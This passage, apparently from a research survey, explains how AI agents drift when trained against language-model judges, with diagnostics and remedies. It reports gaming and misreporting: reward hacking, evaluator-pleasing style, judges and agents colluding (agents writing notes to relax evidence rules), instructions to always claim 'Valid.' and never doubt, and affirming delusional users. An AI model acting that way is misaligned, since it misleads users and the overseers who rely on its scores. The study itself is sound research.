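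A judge that is a frozen copy of the model stays fixed while the model changes. In *When Models Judge Themselves* (2026), a model learns to reason about images and text while a frozen copy of its starting version scores its attempts. The researchers report that using the raw scores directly as the reward amplified the judge's errors and made the model settle too early on answers the judge scored highly. They therefore used a calibrated version of the score to adjust a reward for consistent answers.

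A judge that is always the latest version of the agent behaves differently. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses an especially simple form, in which a reply's reward is the log-probability that the current model gives it. If the KL penalty also measures distance from the current model, the earlier formula for the best policy gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_t(y\mid x)\,e^{\ln\pi_t(y\mid x)/\beta}=\pi_t(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

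With β = 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them. If one phrase starts at 60% and its only alternative at 40%, the first rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%. It becomes dominant because it was slightly more common at the start, not because anyone judged it better.

This restores the symmetry. Swapping the two phrases throughout the model would change both its habit and its score for that habit, so the average reward would stay the same. Either phrase can become dominant, as either code could for Donovan and Noah, and the starting model determines which one does.

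In practice, models that judge their own replies usually follow a rubric, which gives them a more stable standard. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 write four replies to each instruction and score each reply out of 5. Training then made the highest-scoring reply more likely relative to the lowest-scoring one, and the trained model judged the next round.

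| Version | Average reply length | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|
| First, before self-reward | 1,092 | 78.7% |
| Second | 1,552 | 80.4% |
| Third | 2,552 | 81.7% |

Replies more than doubled in length, probably measured in characters, over two rounds of self-reward. GPT-4 preferred the third version to the second in 48% of comparisons, preferred the second in 12%, and rated the rest as ties. The researchers also compared each version with a supervised baseline on 50 instructions, without knowing which was which, and saw steady improvement.

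The growth in length could therefore be partly an improvement and partly drift. Yuan and colleagues note that length may have influenced the comparisons, and they leave open whether reward hacking occurred. The rubric also rewarded style. To earn the fourth point, a reply had to be "clearly written from an AI Assistant's perspective", so a model that sounded more like an assistant was following instructions. The rising agreement with people is encouraging, but it was measured on a fixed set of older replies, not on the longer ones the model had learned to write.

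The idea is now used at a much larger scale. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a series of models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters, describes dropping separate reward models for tasks that a program can't check. Instead, the model under training scores replies against rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves its judging and writing together. The report credits this arrangement with robust scoring and says it needs only a small set of human annotations. Those annotations matter for the symmetry because they are the part that the model can't rewrite.

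Updating a judge can make it harder to exploit. In *Cooper* (2025), a policy trained on mathematics against a fixed reward model collapsed around step 120. Its reward jumped to nearly 1, while accuracy on a standard test fell from 58% to below 52%. When the researchers updated the reward model along with the policy, the reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy ended at 58%. However, an update can correct the reward model in mathematics because researchers can check the answers, and conversation has no such check.

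In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues say that a judge trained alongside the policy can keep up with new kinds of text that a fixed judge would misread. They also warn that the judge and the policy can settle into a new form of reward hacking that is harder to detect.

### Can an agent and its judge form a private convention?

An agent and a judge can develop a private convention only if the judge can change and its own training rewards it for going along with the agent. Repeatedly retraining the judge on human ratings of the agent's latest conversations doesn't reward it for adopting a private meaning, because the raters don't know that meaning. Another method in the survey trains the reward model against the policy, so that one gains when the other loses and neither is rewarded for cooperating.

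The risk is greater when the judge learns from its own verdicts, or when agent and judge share a reward. Donovan's agent could then use a harmless phrase as a signal for a high score, and the judge could learn to respond to it. Any other phrase would have worked just as well, so this would be co-adaptive drift even though one of the two is called a judge.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), the most informative test so far, had Qwen3 models answer school mathematics questions and judge their own answers without an answer key. The answer format left little room for reasoning, which kept accuracy low. In the main runs, with a 4-billion-parameter model, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

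The agent mostly learned to make errors that look right to many readers, rather than a code shared only with its judge. A judge outside the training should have missed such a code, but the starting version of the judge, frozen before training, accepted 65% of the agent's wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after. Judges from other model families also accepted more wrong answers after training, with the rate rising from 76% to 92% for a Gemma judge and from 48% to 57% for a Llama judge.

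The rise is smaller for Llama, so Qwen models may be especially likely to favor some errors. But a weakness shared within a model family isn't a convention, because it exists before the training starts.

The runs also differed in whether exploitation happened and how it affected length. In the Qwen runs, the wrong answers that the judge accepted became shorter. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma model, three of five runs inflated the judge's scores and produced longer outputs. The other two did neither, despite using the same model and method. These runs tested mathematics answers, so they don't show how self-judging would affect politeness in a conversation.

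Agents can also collude with a judge without inventing any language. *PROVE* (2026) studies a game in which one agent judges another's work. If p is the chance that the work is correct, the judge earns an expected 10p points by accepting it without evidence and 10(1 − p) by rejecting it. Accepting therefore earns more whenever the work is more likely right than wrong; at p = 0.8, it earns an expected 8 points, compared with 2 for rejecting.

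The agents in this game learn from feedback in their prompts, and their parameters don't change. In one set of transcripts, 98 of 100 agents wrote themselves a note relaxing the rule on evidence before they first accepted work without evidence. These notes recorded their pact to accept a lower standard of proof.

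## How can one tell which kind of drift has occurred?

The agents in that game left a written record of their pact, but agents rarely do. A researcher usually has transcripts and a score that rose, and "I appreciate your honesty" reads the same whether it pleases a judge or signals something to a partner. To separate the two, the researcher can change one part of the setup at a time and score the conversations again. Each comparison needs a baseline, but the researcher can't assume that agents talk plainly before training.

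### How agents talk without further training

Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes conversations between two copies of the model that were given almost no instructions beyond remarks like "You have complete freedom". In at least 90% of conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most pairs were exchanging spiritual remarks, emoji or blank space. The copies were not being rewarded for any of this, but if they had just been trained on a judge's score, the transcripts would have looked like a clear case of judge-driven drift.

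Giving the model a specific task or role reduces this but doesn't prevent it. In automated tests where Claude Opus 4 had one, about 13% of interactions reached the same state within 50 turns.

Models differ a lot in how much they converge in conversation. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had copies of the same model argue opposite sides of 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. A language model then rated each turn from 0 to 1 on traits such as agreement. Copies of Nvidia's Nemotron averaged 0.84 for agreement despite their opposing roles, while copies of Grok 4.1 averaged 0.12. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) cites a large body of work on this tendency.

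The necessary control is a pair of agents built from the same starting models, with no further training, and run in the same scenarios. The trained and untrained agents should also be compared turn by turn. Suppose an untrained agent's chance of saying thank you is 2% on turn 1, 4% on turn 2, and so on. Its average is 13% over a 12-turn conversation and 21% over a 20-turn one. Training that only made conversations longer would raise this average, so the agent would seem more inclined to say thank you even though its chance of doing so on any given turn hadn't changed. This could easily happen in practice, since SOTOPIA-RL's training made conversations longer.

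### An invented case

Suppose the agents playing Donovan and Noah train together, and their reward is a score from judge A. They could develop a private code because both are learning, and judge-driven drift is also possible because a judge scores their words. All the numbers below are invented average scores, from 0 to 10, for how well Donovan reaches his goal.

| What is scored | Untrained pair | Trained pair | Gain |
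|---|---|---|---|
| Original conversations, judge A | 6.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Conversations with a new partner, judge A | 6.0 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| Original conversations, judge B | 5.8 | 7.0 | 1.2 |
| Original conversations, people | 5.5 | 5.9 | 0.4 |
| Plainer rewrites, judge A | 5.9 | 6.5 | 0.6 |
| Plainer rewrites, people | 5.5 | 5.9 | 0.4 |
| Second training run, judge A | 6.0 | 8.1 | 2.1 |

### Replacing the partner

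The new partner takes over Noah's role without having trained with Donovan's agent. If the gain of 2.0 had come from a private code, most of it would have disappeared, because the new partner wouldn't know the code. Instead, 1.8 points remain, as we would expect if the drift were judge-driven, since judge A still rewards the same phrases.

This test can mislead because agents pick up each other's manners even when nobody trains them. Ko and Geiping also paired different models and measured how far each one moved toward its partner. They converted the final messages into vectors, which represent a text as a list of numbers, and computed

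$$\alpha=\frac{(m-s_A)\cdot(s_B-s_A)}{\lVert s_B-s_A\rVert^2}$$

where s_A is where model A ends up when it talks to its own copy, s_B is the same for model B, and m is where A ends up when it talks to B. A value of 0 means that A didn't move toward B's usual endpoint, and 1 means that it moved the full distance in that direction. GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67 and Claude Haiku 0.27. Flattery spread this way too: models flattered more when they talked to GPT-4o mini or Qwen 3.5 than when they talked to their own copies.

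A curt new partner might make Donovan's agent drop its thank-yous, and the lower score would look like the loss of a shared code. Researchers can guard against this by using several new partners and also pairing each one with the untrained agent, as in the table. The new partners must come from outside the training run, because an earlier version of Noah's agent may have already learned part of the code.

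### Replacing the judge

The gain is only 1.2 when measured with judge B, which supplied none of the reward. If nothing else differs between the judges, 0.8 of the original gain came from preferences specific to judge A. The remaining 1.2 may not be a real improvement, because the judges may share a bias.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes. On a set of four-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

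In their other test, which is closer to judging, twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers subtracted a human rating from each model's rating. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these differences correlated at about 0.65. Some of that correlation is an artefact, because any error in the human rating affects both differences. The result also concerns résumés, not conversational style. Still, a second judge is clearly far from independent of the first. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) points out that models may agree because they reason well separately or because they inherited the same habits from training, and that one can't tell which from agreement alone.

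Choosing a judge from another model family helps somewhat. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), a second judge from the same family recovered only part of the accuracy that the first had lost because of a biasing cue. A judge from another family did better on three of the four biases tested, but the best family depended on the bias.

Swapping judges can also exaggerate the problem. If judge B rarely uses the top of the scale, its scores will show smaller gains for everything, including real improvements. If judge B penalizes padding too harshly, as some newer judges do, its scores may hide an improvement in a wordy agent.

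### Asking people and rewriting the text

People see a gain of 0.4 points. A further 0.8 points appeared in both judges' scores but not in people's, so swapping judges alone would not have revealed the discrepancy. *Faithful or Fabricated?* cites one bias that only a human comparison would expose, in which language-model judges marked down expressions of uncertainty and people did not.

Human ratings need large samples. If scores for single conversations have a standard deviation of 2 points, a comparison of 28 conversations per pair has a standard error of about 0.5. That is precise enough to distinguish a gain of 0.4 from one of 2.0, but not from zero. With 200 conversations per pair, the standard error falls to 0.2.

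People may also miss a private code, because a coded sentence can read well. It is better to ask them to predict what Noah's agent will do next. If the agent reliably acts on "I appreciate your honesty" in a way that readers can't predict, the phrase probably carries extra meaning.

To test how much the wording affects the score, one can make each transcript shorter or plainer, keep every offer and argument, and have the same judge score it again. Judge A's gain falls from 2.0 to 0.6, while the gain that people report stays at 0.4, so 1.4 points of Judge A's gain depended on wording that people didn't value.

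*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) applies a test like this to a word game. A model has to link two words through common phrases, for example from "deep" to "nowhere" by way of "down", and then criticise its own answer. A judge reads the whole reply and decides whether the links are valid. Under one set of instructions, the model mostly praised its links instead of criticising them, and its average reward was 0.63.

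The researchers also had the judge score the links with all commentary removed. They published this score only as part of an average with the share of replies that contained honest self-criticism. That average was 0.24 and the share was 8%, so the score without commentary must have been about 2 × 0.24 − 0.08 = 0.40. Removing the praise lowered the same links' score by more than a third.

Deleting commentary is easier in a word game than in a conversation, where the rewriter may drop a concession along with the courtesy around it and so make a real improvement look like a change in style. If a language model does the rewriting, it may also add phrasing that the judge likes. Rewriting the untrained pair's transcripts the same way helps to detect such side effects. In the table, their score barely changes, from 6.0 to 5.9. People should also check that the rewrites kept the content.

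To detect a code, researchers have to give the rewritten message to Noah's agent and let it respond. Rescoring a finished transcript can't reveal one, because the agent has already replied. If the agent makes different decisions after "thanks for being so open" than after "I appreciate your honesty", the choice of phrase affects it in a way that a reader wouldn't expect.

### Training again with another random seed

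A random seed fixes the chance elements of a training run. Repeating the training with a new seed should reproduce habits that the judge rewards, but it may not reproduce a private code. In the invented case, the second run gains 2.1 and produces the same thank-yous.

However, runs can resemble each other without any judge. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes models trained on their own output for ten generations. Across five seeds, the differences between the runs' texts fell by more than half, apparently because all the runs drifted toward what the starting model already tended to produce. Runs with the same model and method can also differ, as Zhou's did with Gemma.

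Researchers can pair Donovan's agent from one run with Noah's agent from the other. Any code that the runs don't share should then stop working. They can also keep the seed and change the judge used in training. If the habits change with the judge, the starting model alone can't explain them.

In this invented example, the drift is probably judge-driven. Of the 2.0-point gain, 0.4 points are an improvement that people recognise, 0.8 come from a taste the two judges share, and 0.8 come from judge A alone. Plainer wording removes most of the gain that people don't recognise as improvement, while a new partner removes almost none of the total gain. If the agents had developed a private code, the gain with a new partner would probably have been near zero.

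### Counting habits

Scores don't show which habits changed. For that, researchers can count features of the text. Here are some invented counts for the same pair:

| Measure | Untrained pair | Trained pair |
|---|---|---|
| Words per turn | 35 | 70 |
| Thanks and affirmations per turn | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Thanks and affirmations per 100 words | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| Four-word sequences repeated within an episode | 5% | 6% |
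| Chance that two episodes open the same way | 5% | 49% |

Expressions of thanks tripled per turn but rose by only half per word, because the turns doubled in length. Both figures are worth reporting, since the rate per turn reflects how much thanking a listener hears each turn, while the rate per word shows whether the mix of language changed. A simple word list will miss phrases like "that means a lot to me", and it doesn't show whether the thanks were deserved.

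Repetition within an episode hardly changed. The formula shows up only across episodes, in the last row, which is the sum of squared shares:

$$C=\sum_k p_k^2$$

where p_k is the share of episodes that begin with opening k. Twenty equally common openings give 5%. If one opening takes 70% and thirty others take 1% each, the result is 49%. A reader who sees one conversation at a time would notice nothing odd. Longer texts repeat themselves more by chance, so repetition rates should come from stretches of equal length.

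A high average can also come from only a few episodes. In 200 conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4, a spiral emoji appeared 15 times per conversation on average, or about 3,000 times in all. One conversation contained 2,725 of them, and more than four fifths contained none. A report should therefore give both a habit's average frequency and the share of episodes in which it appears.

### Two different probabilities

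Researchers also measure drift with a language model's probabilities, but two quite different quantities go by similar names:

$$F=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln p_{\mathrm{LM}}(y\mid x)\right],\qquad G=\mathbb{E}_{y^{*}\sim P^{\mathrm{HL}}}\left[\ln \pi(y^{*}\mid x)\right]$$

F, which Lazaridou and colleagues used in the picture game, measures how probable the agent's text is under a general language model. G, which Gandhi and colleagues tracked, measures how probable human text is under the trained agent π.

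Suppose people begin 40% of their replies with "good point" and 5% with each of twelve other openings. A general language model has learned these proportions exactly. After training, an agent begins 95% of its replies with "good point".

| Agent | F | G |
|---|---|---|
| Talks as people do | −2.16 | −2.16 |
| Says "good point" 95% of the time | −1.02 | −3.31 |

The padded agent scores as more natural than people on F. F is highest for an agent that always gives the most predictable reply, so it detects gibberish but also gives clichés high scores. G falls because the agent has almost stopped using the twelve other openings.

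G has two problems. It requires human replies to the same conversations, so someone would have to write a reply to, for example, turn 12 of a negotiation between two agents. It also falls when the agent stops making common human mistakes. F takes little compute, but a general model that has had chat training may assign a higher probability to effusive text than to people's writing.

### Finding habits nobody thought to count

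Counting works only for habits that someone already suspects. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to find candidate habits automatically in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and fight over Europe. They trained a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which earned 1 point for each supply centre it gained and 0.02 for each message it sent during movement phases, so 50 messages were worth as much as a centre. The training used no language-model judge and no KL penalty.

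The researchers fed the text of the games to a separate model, Gemma 3. They then applied a sparse autoencoder, a network that split the model's internal activity into 262,000 features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable kind of text. For each feature, they checked whether its activity in the agent's own text rose or fell during training. A language model described the most promising features and grouped the similar ones.

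Each group was tested by showing language models one excerpt from early in training and one from late, and asking which came first or last. For 26 of 29 groups, a description of the suspected change made the answers significantly more accurate. Only 3 of 14 hypotheses from a language model that had read summaries of the games passed this test.

The agent had begun calling itself an emperor, using royal titles and referring to Napoleon. It also wrote more messages in foreign languages and more garbled text. Nobody had rewarded any of this directly, and Yan and colleagues don't establish what caused these changes, which their method detects but doesn't explain. They also don't report whether the other six players were learning, so the imperial style can't be attributed to either kind of drift.

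The agent also began to send duplicate messages, which the 0.02 bonus explains. But it wrote duplicate diary entries too, which received no reward. This complicates diagnosis, because a habit learned through reward can spread to unrewarded behavior. If Donovan's agent thanks people in private notes that no judge reads, the judge may still be the cause.

The descriptions were less useful to people than to language models. In a test with 32 volunteers, 7 of 12 groups improved the volunteers' guesses. The hint about imperial role-play raised accuracy by 35 percentage points, while the hint about foreign languages lowered it by 28, partly because several excerpts contained no foreign language. The evidence comes from one game and two training runs, only one of which improved the agent's play.

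### Putting the exploit into words

Biddulph and Carroll instead looked for the cause by asking what the reward favours. They optimised the agent's instructions without changing its parameters. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters attempts some tasks, and a stronger model reads the replies and their rewards, then rewrites the instructions. A rewrite that earns more reward on the same tasks joins a pool for further revision. The result is a page of English, so a person can read what the optimiser found.

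They tried this on three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. In the word game, the best instructions told the model to state "Valid." confidently for every link and never "express doubt about your own answer". Another task rewarded the model for agreeing with delusional ideas, but only when the user's history showed great trust in AI. The instructions for that task described how to recognise such users and told the model to be "affirming, enthusiastic, and confident" with them. These instructions are very close to a description of an evaluator-pleasing style.

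For comparison, the researchers trained the same model with reinforcement learning on the same rewards and searched its written reasoning for signs of the trick. In the word game, among models that exploited the reward most often, the reasoning mentioned the trick about 1% of the time, compared with 93% for the optimised instructions. However, those instructions came from runs in which the researchers had told the optimiser to look for exploits. Without that hint, only one run found the trick reliably, and its instructions stated it 32% of the time.

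Researchers can also delete the sentence from the instructions and see whether the behaviour changes. When Biddulph and Carroll deleted the parts that described the trick in the word game, the share of replies without honest self-criticism fell from 47% to 25%. This is better evidence of a cause than a correlation with training time, but it applies to the instructed model, not to one whose parameters have changed. An agent trained by reinforcement learning might exploit the same reward in another way. To address this, they also tried showing the optimiser replies from the trained model so that it could describe what that model had learned.

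The method can miss habits the model already has, which matters for polite agents. In an earlier version of the word game, the model rarely criticised itself whatever its instructions were, so the optimised instructions did not need a rule against self-criticism. Similarly, if a chat model already thanks people often, the best instructions for pleasing a judge may never mention thanks.

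## What reduces judge-driven drift, and at what cost?

Once researchers trace drift to the judge, they can change the training to reduce it. Older work on agents that adapt to each other offers four remedies: a KL penalty, human text mixed into the training, seeded iterated learning, and multitask training. Researchers designed these to stop a speaker and a listener from drifting away from English together, so they may not work when a judge causes the drift.

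### A KL penalty

When two agents learn together, even a weak KL penalty can break the tie between English and its mirror image. A judge creates no such tie, so in the film example the penalty has to outweigh the polite reply's one-point lead. Keeping that reply's share from rising above 25%, when it starts at 20%, would take a β of about 3.5. At that strength, a reply that was truly better by one point would also rise only from 20% to 25%, because the penalty has the same effect whether the lead comes from a bonus or from quality.

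A moderate penalty has also failed. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". They set β at 0.2, ten times the value He and colleagues used, and kept the graders fixed. When a grader gave higher rewards to long answers, the model in all eight runs also gave long answers to questions it had never trained on.

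### Human text

Another option is to keep training the agent on human conversation while it learns from the judge. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[S(x,y)\right]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{y^{*}\sim P^{\mathrm{HL}}}\left[\ln\pi(y^{*}\mid x)\right]$$

where α is the weight on human text. Apart from a constant, the second term is −α times language drift as Sullivan and Koller define it. This remedy therefore penalises distance from human language itself, not from the starting model. The best policy is

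$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{\alpha\,P^{\mathrm{HL}}(y\mid x)}{\lambda(x)-S(x,y)}$$

with λ(x) set so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose people, like the starting model, thank Noah in 20% of replies. The polite reply's share after training is then:

| Strength (β or α) | With a KL penalty | With human text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 45% |
| 0.25 | 93% | 81% |
| 0.02 | Almost 100% | 98.4% |

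In the last row, the plain reply has a 1.6% share with human text but less than one in 10²¹ under the KL penalty. Human text thus keeps ordinary replies from disappearing, but the polite reply still takes over when the judge's score is weighted much more heavily. Training only on the likelihood of human replies, which worked well on DailyDialog, is the limiting case with no judge.

The evidence on how reducing drift affects task performance comes from the translation game, in which both translators learn. In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020), Lu, Singhal and colleagues gave human translations a weight of 0.1, and the English still drifted. Weights of 1 and 5 stopped the drift but left the German 0.9 and 3.6 BLEU points below their own method's result. In a follow-up, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020), the same group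 found that the English collapsed anyway after about 150,000 steps, and that a larger weight only delayed the collapse.

The collapse came when the task and the human text began to push the parameters in opposite directions. The researchers suspect a mismatch between the human text, which came from talks, and the task, which used image captions. Training an agent to negotiate would presumably require text from human negotiations, which someone would have to collect.

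### Seeded iterated learning

Lu and colleagues' own method borrows from research on how languages change as each generation learns from the last. It repeats four steps:

1. Copy the current speaker and listener, the *students*, to make a pair of *teachers*.
2. Train the teachers together on the task reward for a limited number of steps.
3. Have the teacher speaker write messages for many scenarios, taking its most probable word each time, and train the student speaker to imitate them for a limited number of steps.
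4. Freeze the student speaker while the student listener adapts to it, then start again.

The third step filters the teacher's language. A student with little time to learn picks up the regular parts but misses much of the irregular part, where a new private code tends to be.

| Training in the translation game | Change in German BLEU | Change in English BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| English translator frozen | +5.3 | 0 |
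| Both learn from the task alone | +11.3 | −10.2 |
| Seeded iterated learning | +12.6 | About 0 |

The method preserved the English without reducing task performance, but it has to run throughout training. When Lu and colleagues stopped it partway and continued with ordinary training, the English score fell sharply.

A judge's favourite phrases would probably pass through this filter, because a habit such as opening every reply with thanks is very regular and easy to imitate. The third step could even strengthen it. If a teacher thanks Noah in 60% of replies, its most probable opening is always a thank-you, so the student trains only on replies that open that way. Nobody appears to have tested this, but the translation results hint at it. The agent's English became more probable under a general language model, while human translations were less probable under the agent than when human text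 was mixed in, as would also be expected of an agent prone to clichés.

The follow-up study combined the two methods by adding human text to the teachers' training. This avoided the late collapse and gave the best English score, though human translations were still less probable than after training on human text alone.

### Multitask training

*Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* proposes giving one listener several speakers with different tasks. In the toy game with the red and blue buttons, suppose a situation that calls for red in one task calls for blue in the other. Let s₁ and s₂ be the probabilities that the two speakers say "push red" in that situation, and e the probability that the listener pushes the button named. The slope of the total reward for the listener is

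$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial e}=2(s_1-s_2)$$

If the speakers start out the same, this slope is zero and the listener does not change at first. A listener that mostly follows English (e above one half) rewards the first speaker for saying "push red" more often and the second for saying it less often. This makes the slope positive, and the listener becomes more literal. Jacob and colleagues prove that such a listener never drifts in this simple game.

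The method was also tested in a strategy game, where a speaker orders units such as spearmen and a listener builds and moves them. With an unfamiliar speaker trained only to imitate people, a listener trained on three versions of the rules won 60.7% of games, compared with 48.4% for one trained on a single version. The chance of building the wrong unit, summed over unit types, fell from 2.98 to 1.98, so much of the drift remained. One reason is that spearmen were slightly stronger than swordsmen, so a listener gained by building spearmen when told to build swordsmen.

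Multitask training depends on tasks that make conflicting demands on the same words. If one judge overrates thanks in every task, the tasks don't conflict, and adding more may teach the habit more broadly. An experiment on mathematics problems supports this. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from Google DeepMind, found that reward learned from a judge carried over to new problems better than reward learned from an answer key. The paper infers that a judge's exploitable errors vary less between questions than mathematical skill does. For multitask training to help, the tasks would have to reward different tastes, for instance by including users who want different things.

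Freezing the listener is a more direct way to prevent a private code, as the picture game showed. But if the frozen listener supplies the reward, the speaker can learn to exploit its quirks, just as it can with a judge. In a post about their paper, the DeepMind researchers write that they suspect strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will end up exploiting its flaws unless something else in the training prevents it.

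### Controlling length

Length is the easiest feature of style to target because a program can count words. *How2Everything* (2026) describes models that learned from a judge to write how-to instructions. Some runs added a reward for staying close to the length of a reference answer.

| Model | Length reward | Benchmark score | Length relative to reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Yes | 43.5 | 1.01 |
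| Qwen3 4B | No | 54.4 | 1.34 |
| Qwen3 8B | Yes | 48.6 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 8B | No | 67.0 | 1.53 |

Keeping to the length limit lowered scores by 11 and 18 points. The researchers attribute the higher scores without the limit to verbosity hacking, but the figures alone are not enough to rule out that some of the extra words were useful.

In another experiment, a length penalty shortened answers without seeming to lower their quality. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges: Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards* (not Soumik's paper of the same main title), trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions with each of five fixed judges. They cut off test answers at 4,000 characters. Before training, 4% of the model's answers reached this limit. After training, 16% to 97% did, depending on the judge. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, a length penalty reduced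 the share of answers reaching the limit from 43% to 0.2%, and the test score rose from 0.296 to 0.314. However, GPT-4o mini also graded the test, and long answers may have lost points because they were cut off.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) give the clearest account of how a length penalty can go wrong. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a fixed reward model, subtracting λ/100 from the reward for each token, with four runs at each value of λ.

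| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Correct answers to open factual questions | 56% | 41% |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | Baseline | Unchanged |

Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the change. Hedging takes words, and at λ = 8 the penalty subtracted a full unit of reward for every 12 or 13 tokens, so the model increased its reward by dropping hedges. A developer who checked only length would have concluded that the penalty had worked. On DailyDialog, too, penalising length led to other tricks in its place.

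A length penalty might also encourage sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, so a length penalty favours agreement. In the training runs, though, the measured rate of sycophancy didn't change significantly.

Developers can also correct the scores before training by fitting the trend of reward against length and subtracting it. Lamparth and colleagues tested a published correction of this kind on five reward models. Over a set of general prompts, it reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But among replies to the same prompt, the four strongest models now scored shorter replies higher, and in three of them this bias was larger than the original one. GRPO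 compares replies to the same prompt, so this hidden bias is the one that would affect training.

They prove that no test on a fixed set of replies can rule out such failures, even when the true quality of each reply is known. The same correction can succeed with one starting model and trade one bias for another with a second, even though every result on the fixed set is identical. Telling these cases apart requires measuring length and other features in text from the trained policies. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough of this evidence.

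The form of the penalty may matter. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) multiplies the reward by a factor based on length relative to the other replies in the group, instead of subtracting a penalty, so a worthless reply can't gain reward by being short. The paper reports fewer tokens with no loss of ability, both with learned rewards and with those a program can check. However, length controls do little to discourage a three-word thank-you, for the same reason that CollabLLM's token penalty didn't.

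### More criteria and more judges

Scoring several qualities separately should dilute a bonus that affects only one of them. If saying thanks adds 1 point to the relationship score and nothing to goal or knowledge, the average of the three rises by 0.33. But if the pleasant tone also adds half a point to each score, the average rises by 0.83. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's biases as one joint term because wordiness, sycophancy and self-praise are hard to separate. SOTOPIA-RL combined three dimensions, and its agent's utterances doubled in length.

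Using several judges faces a similar limit. If K judges have biases of similar size that correlate at ρ, averaging their scores reduces the typical bias to

$$\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{K}}$$

times that of one judge. At a correlation of 0.65, about what Kim and colleagues found for résumé ratings, five judges still leave 85% of the bias, and no number of judges gets it below 81%.

Yue and Vance made their judges strict so that models would learn to abstain when unsure. One judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. A Llama model trained on its verdicts then refused to name 98% of the capitals in this category that it had known, although it had never trained on those questions. A majority vote of five judges from different laboratories still rejected 10 or 11 of the 12, and the two models trained on that vote lost 85% and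 95% of the capitals they had known.

Yue and Vance did better without a judge, by rewarding the answer the model had given most often before training. On new questions, their models scored within 0.2 points out of 100 of models trained on the answer key, and they kept about nine in ten of the former capitals. The method works because short factual answers can be counted, but in conversation it would reward whatever opening is already most common.

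How developers combine the judges also matters. Liu, Harrington and colleagues averaged the scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1, and the trained model scored 0.307 on medical questions, below the 0.338 it reached with DeepSeek alone. They then ignored replies on which the judges strongly disagreed by giving each one its group's average reward, so that its advantage was zero. This affected about 5% of replies and raised the score to 0.347.

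Liu, Harrington and colleagues' best version, which dropped cases where the two training judges disagreed and gave more weight to confident judges, scored 0.364, against 0.339 for the best single judge. But GPT-4o mini was both one of the training judges and the grader of the test. On science questions with an answer key, the score rose only from 40.6% to 41.2%. Dropping disagreements also can't catch a phrase that both judges overrate, because they agree on it.

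Developers can also update a judge with new human ratings as the agent drifts. At the rates SOTOPIA's raters earned, rating 200 conversations would cost about $1,000 per round. In *Cooper*, updating the scorer prevented collapse, but only on mathematics, where a program could supply the corrections. Lamparth and colleagues warn that each round may move a bias somewhere else, where developers would have to find it in the next round. The agent can also exploit the current judge until the next update.

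### Rewards that a rule can check

A program that scores answers by running code or comparing a number with the right answer doesn't reward a warm tone. *RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses such programs wherever possible. An agent running on GPT-5 picks a suitable scorer from a library for each training prompt. If there is none, the agent writes a checking program or downloads a specialised reward model, and adds it to the library.

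The researchers trained two models of 8 billion parameters on a mixture of mathematics, programming, translation and chat. For comparison, they trained the same models with GPT-5 judging everything, and with scorers they had chosen by hand. These are the results for Qwen3 8B:

| Training reward | School mathematics | Programming | Chat, scored by GPT-5 | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 | 6.3 | 71.7 | 1,064 |
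| GPT-5 as judge | 92.0 | 21.5 | 78.3 | 1,462 |
| Scorers chosen by hand | 95.3 | 8.5 | 74.6 | 693 |
| RLAR | 93.7 | 23.3 | 74.8 | 986 |

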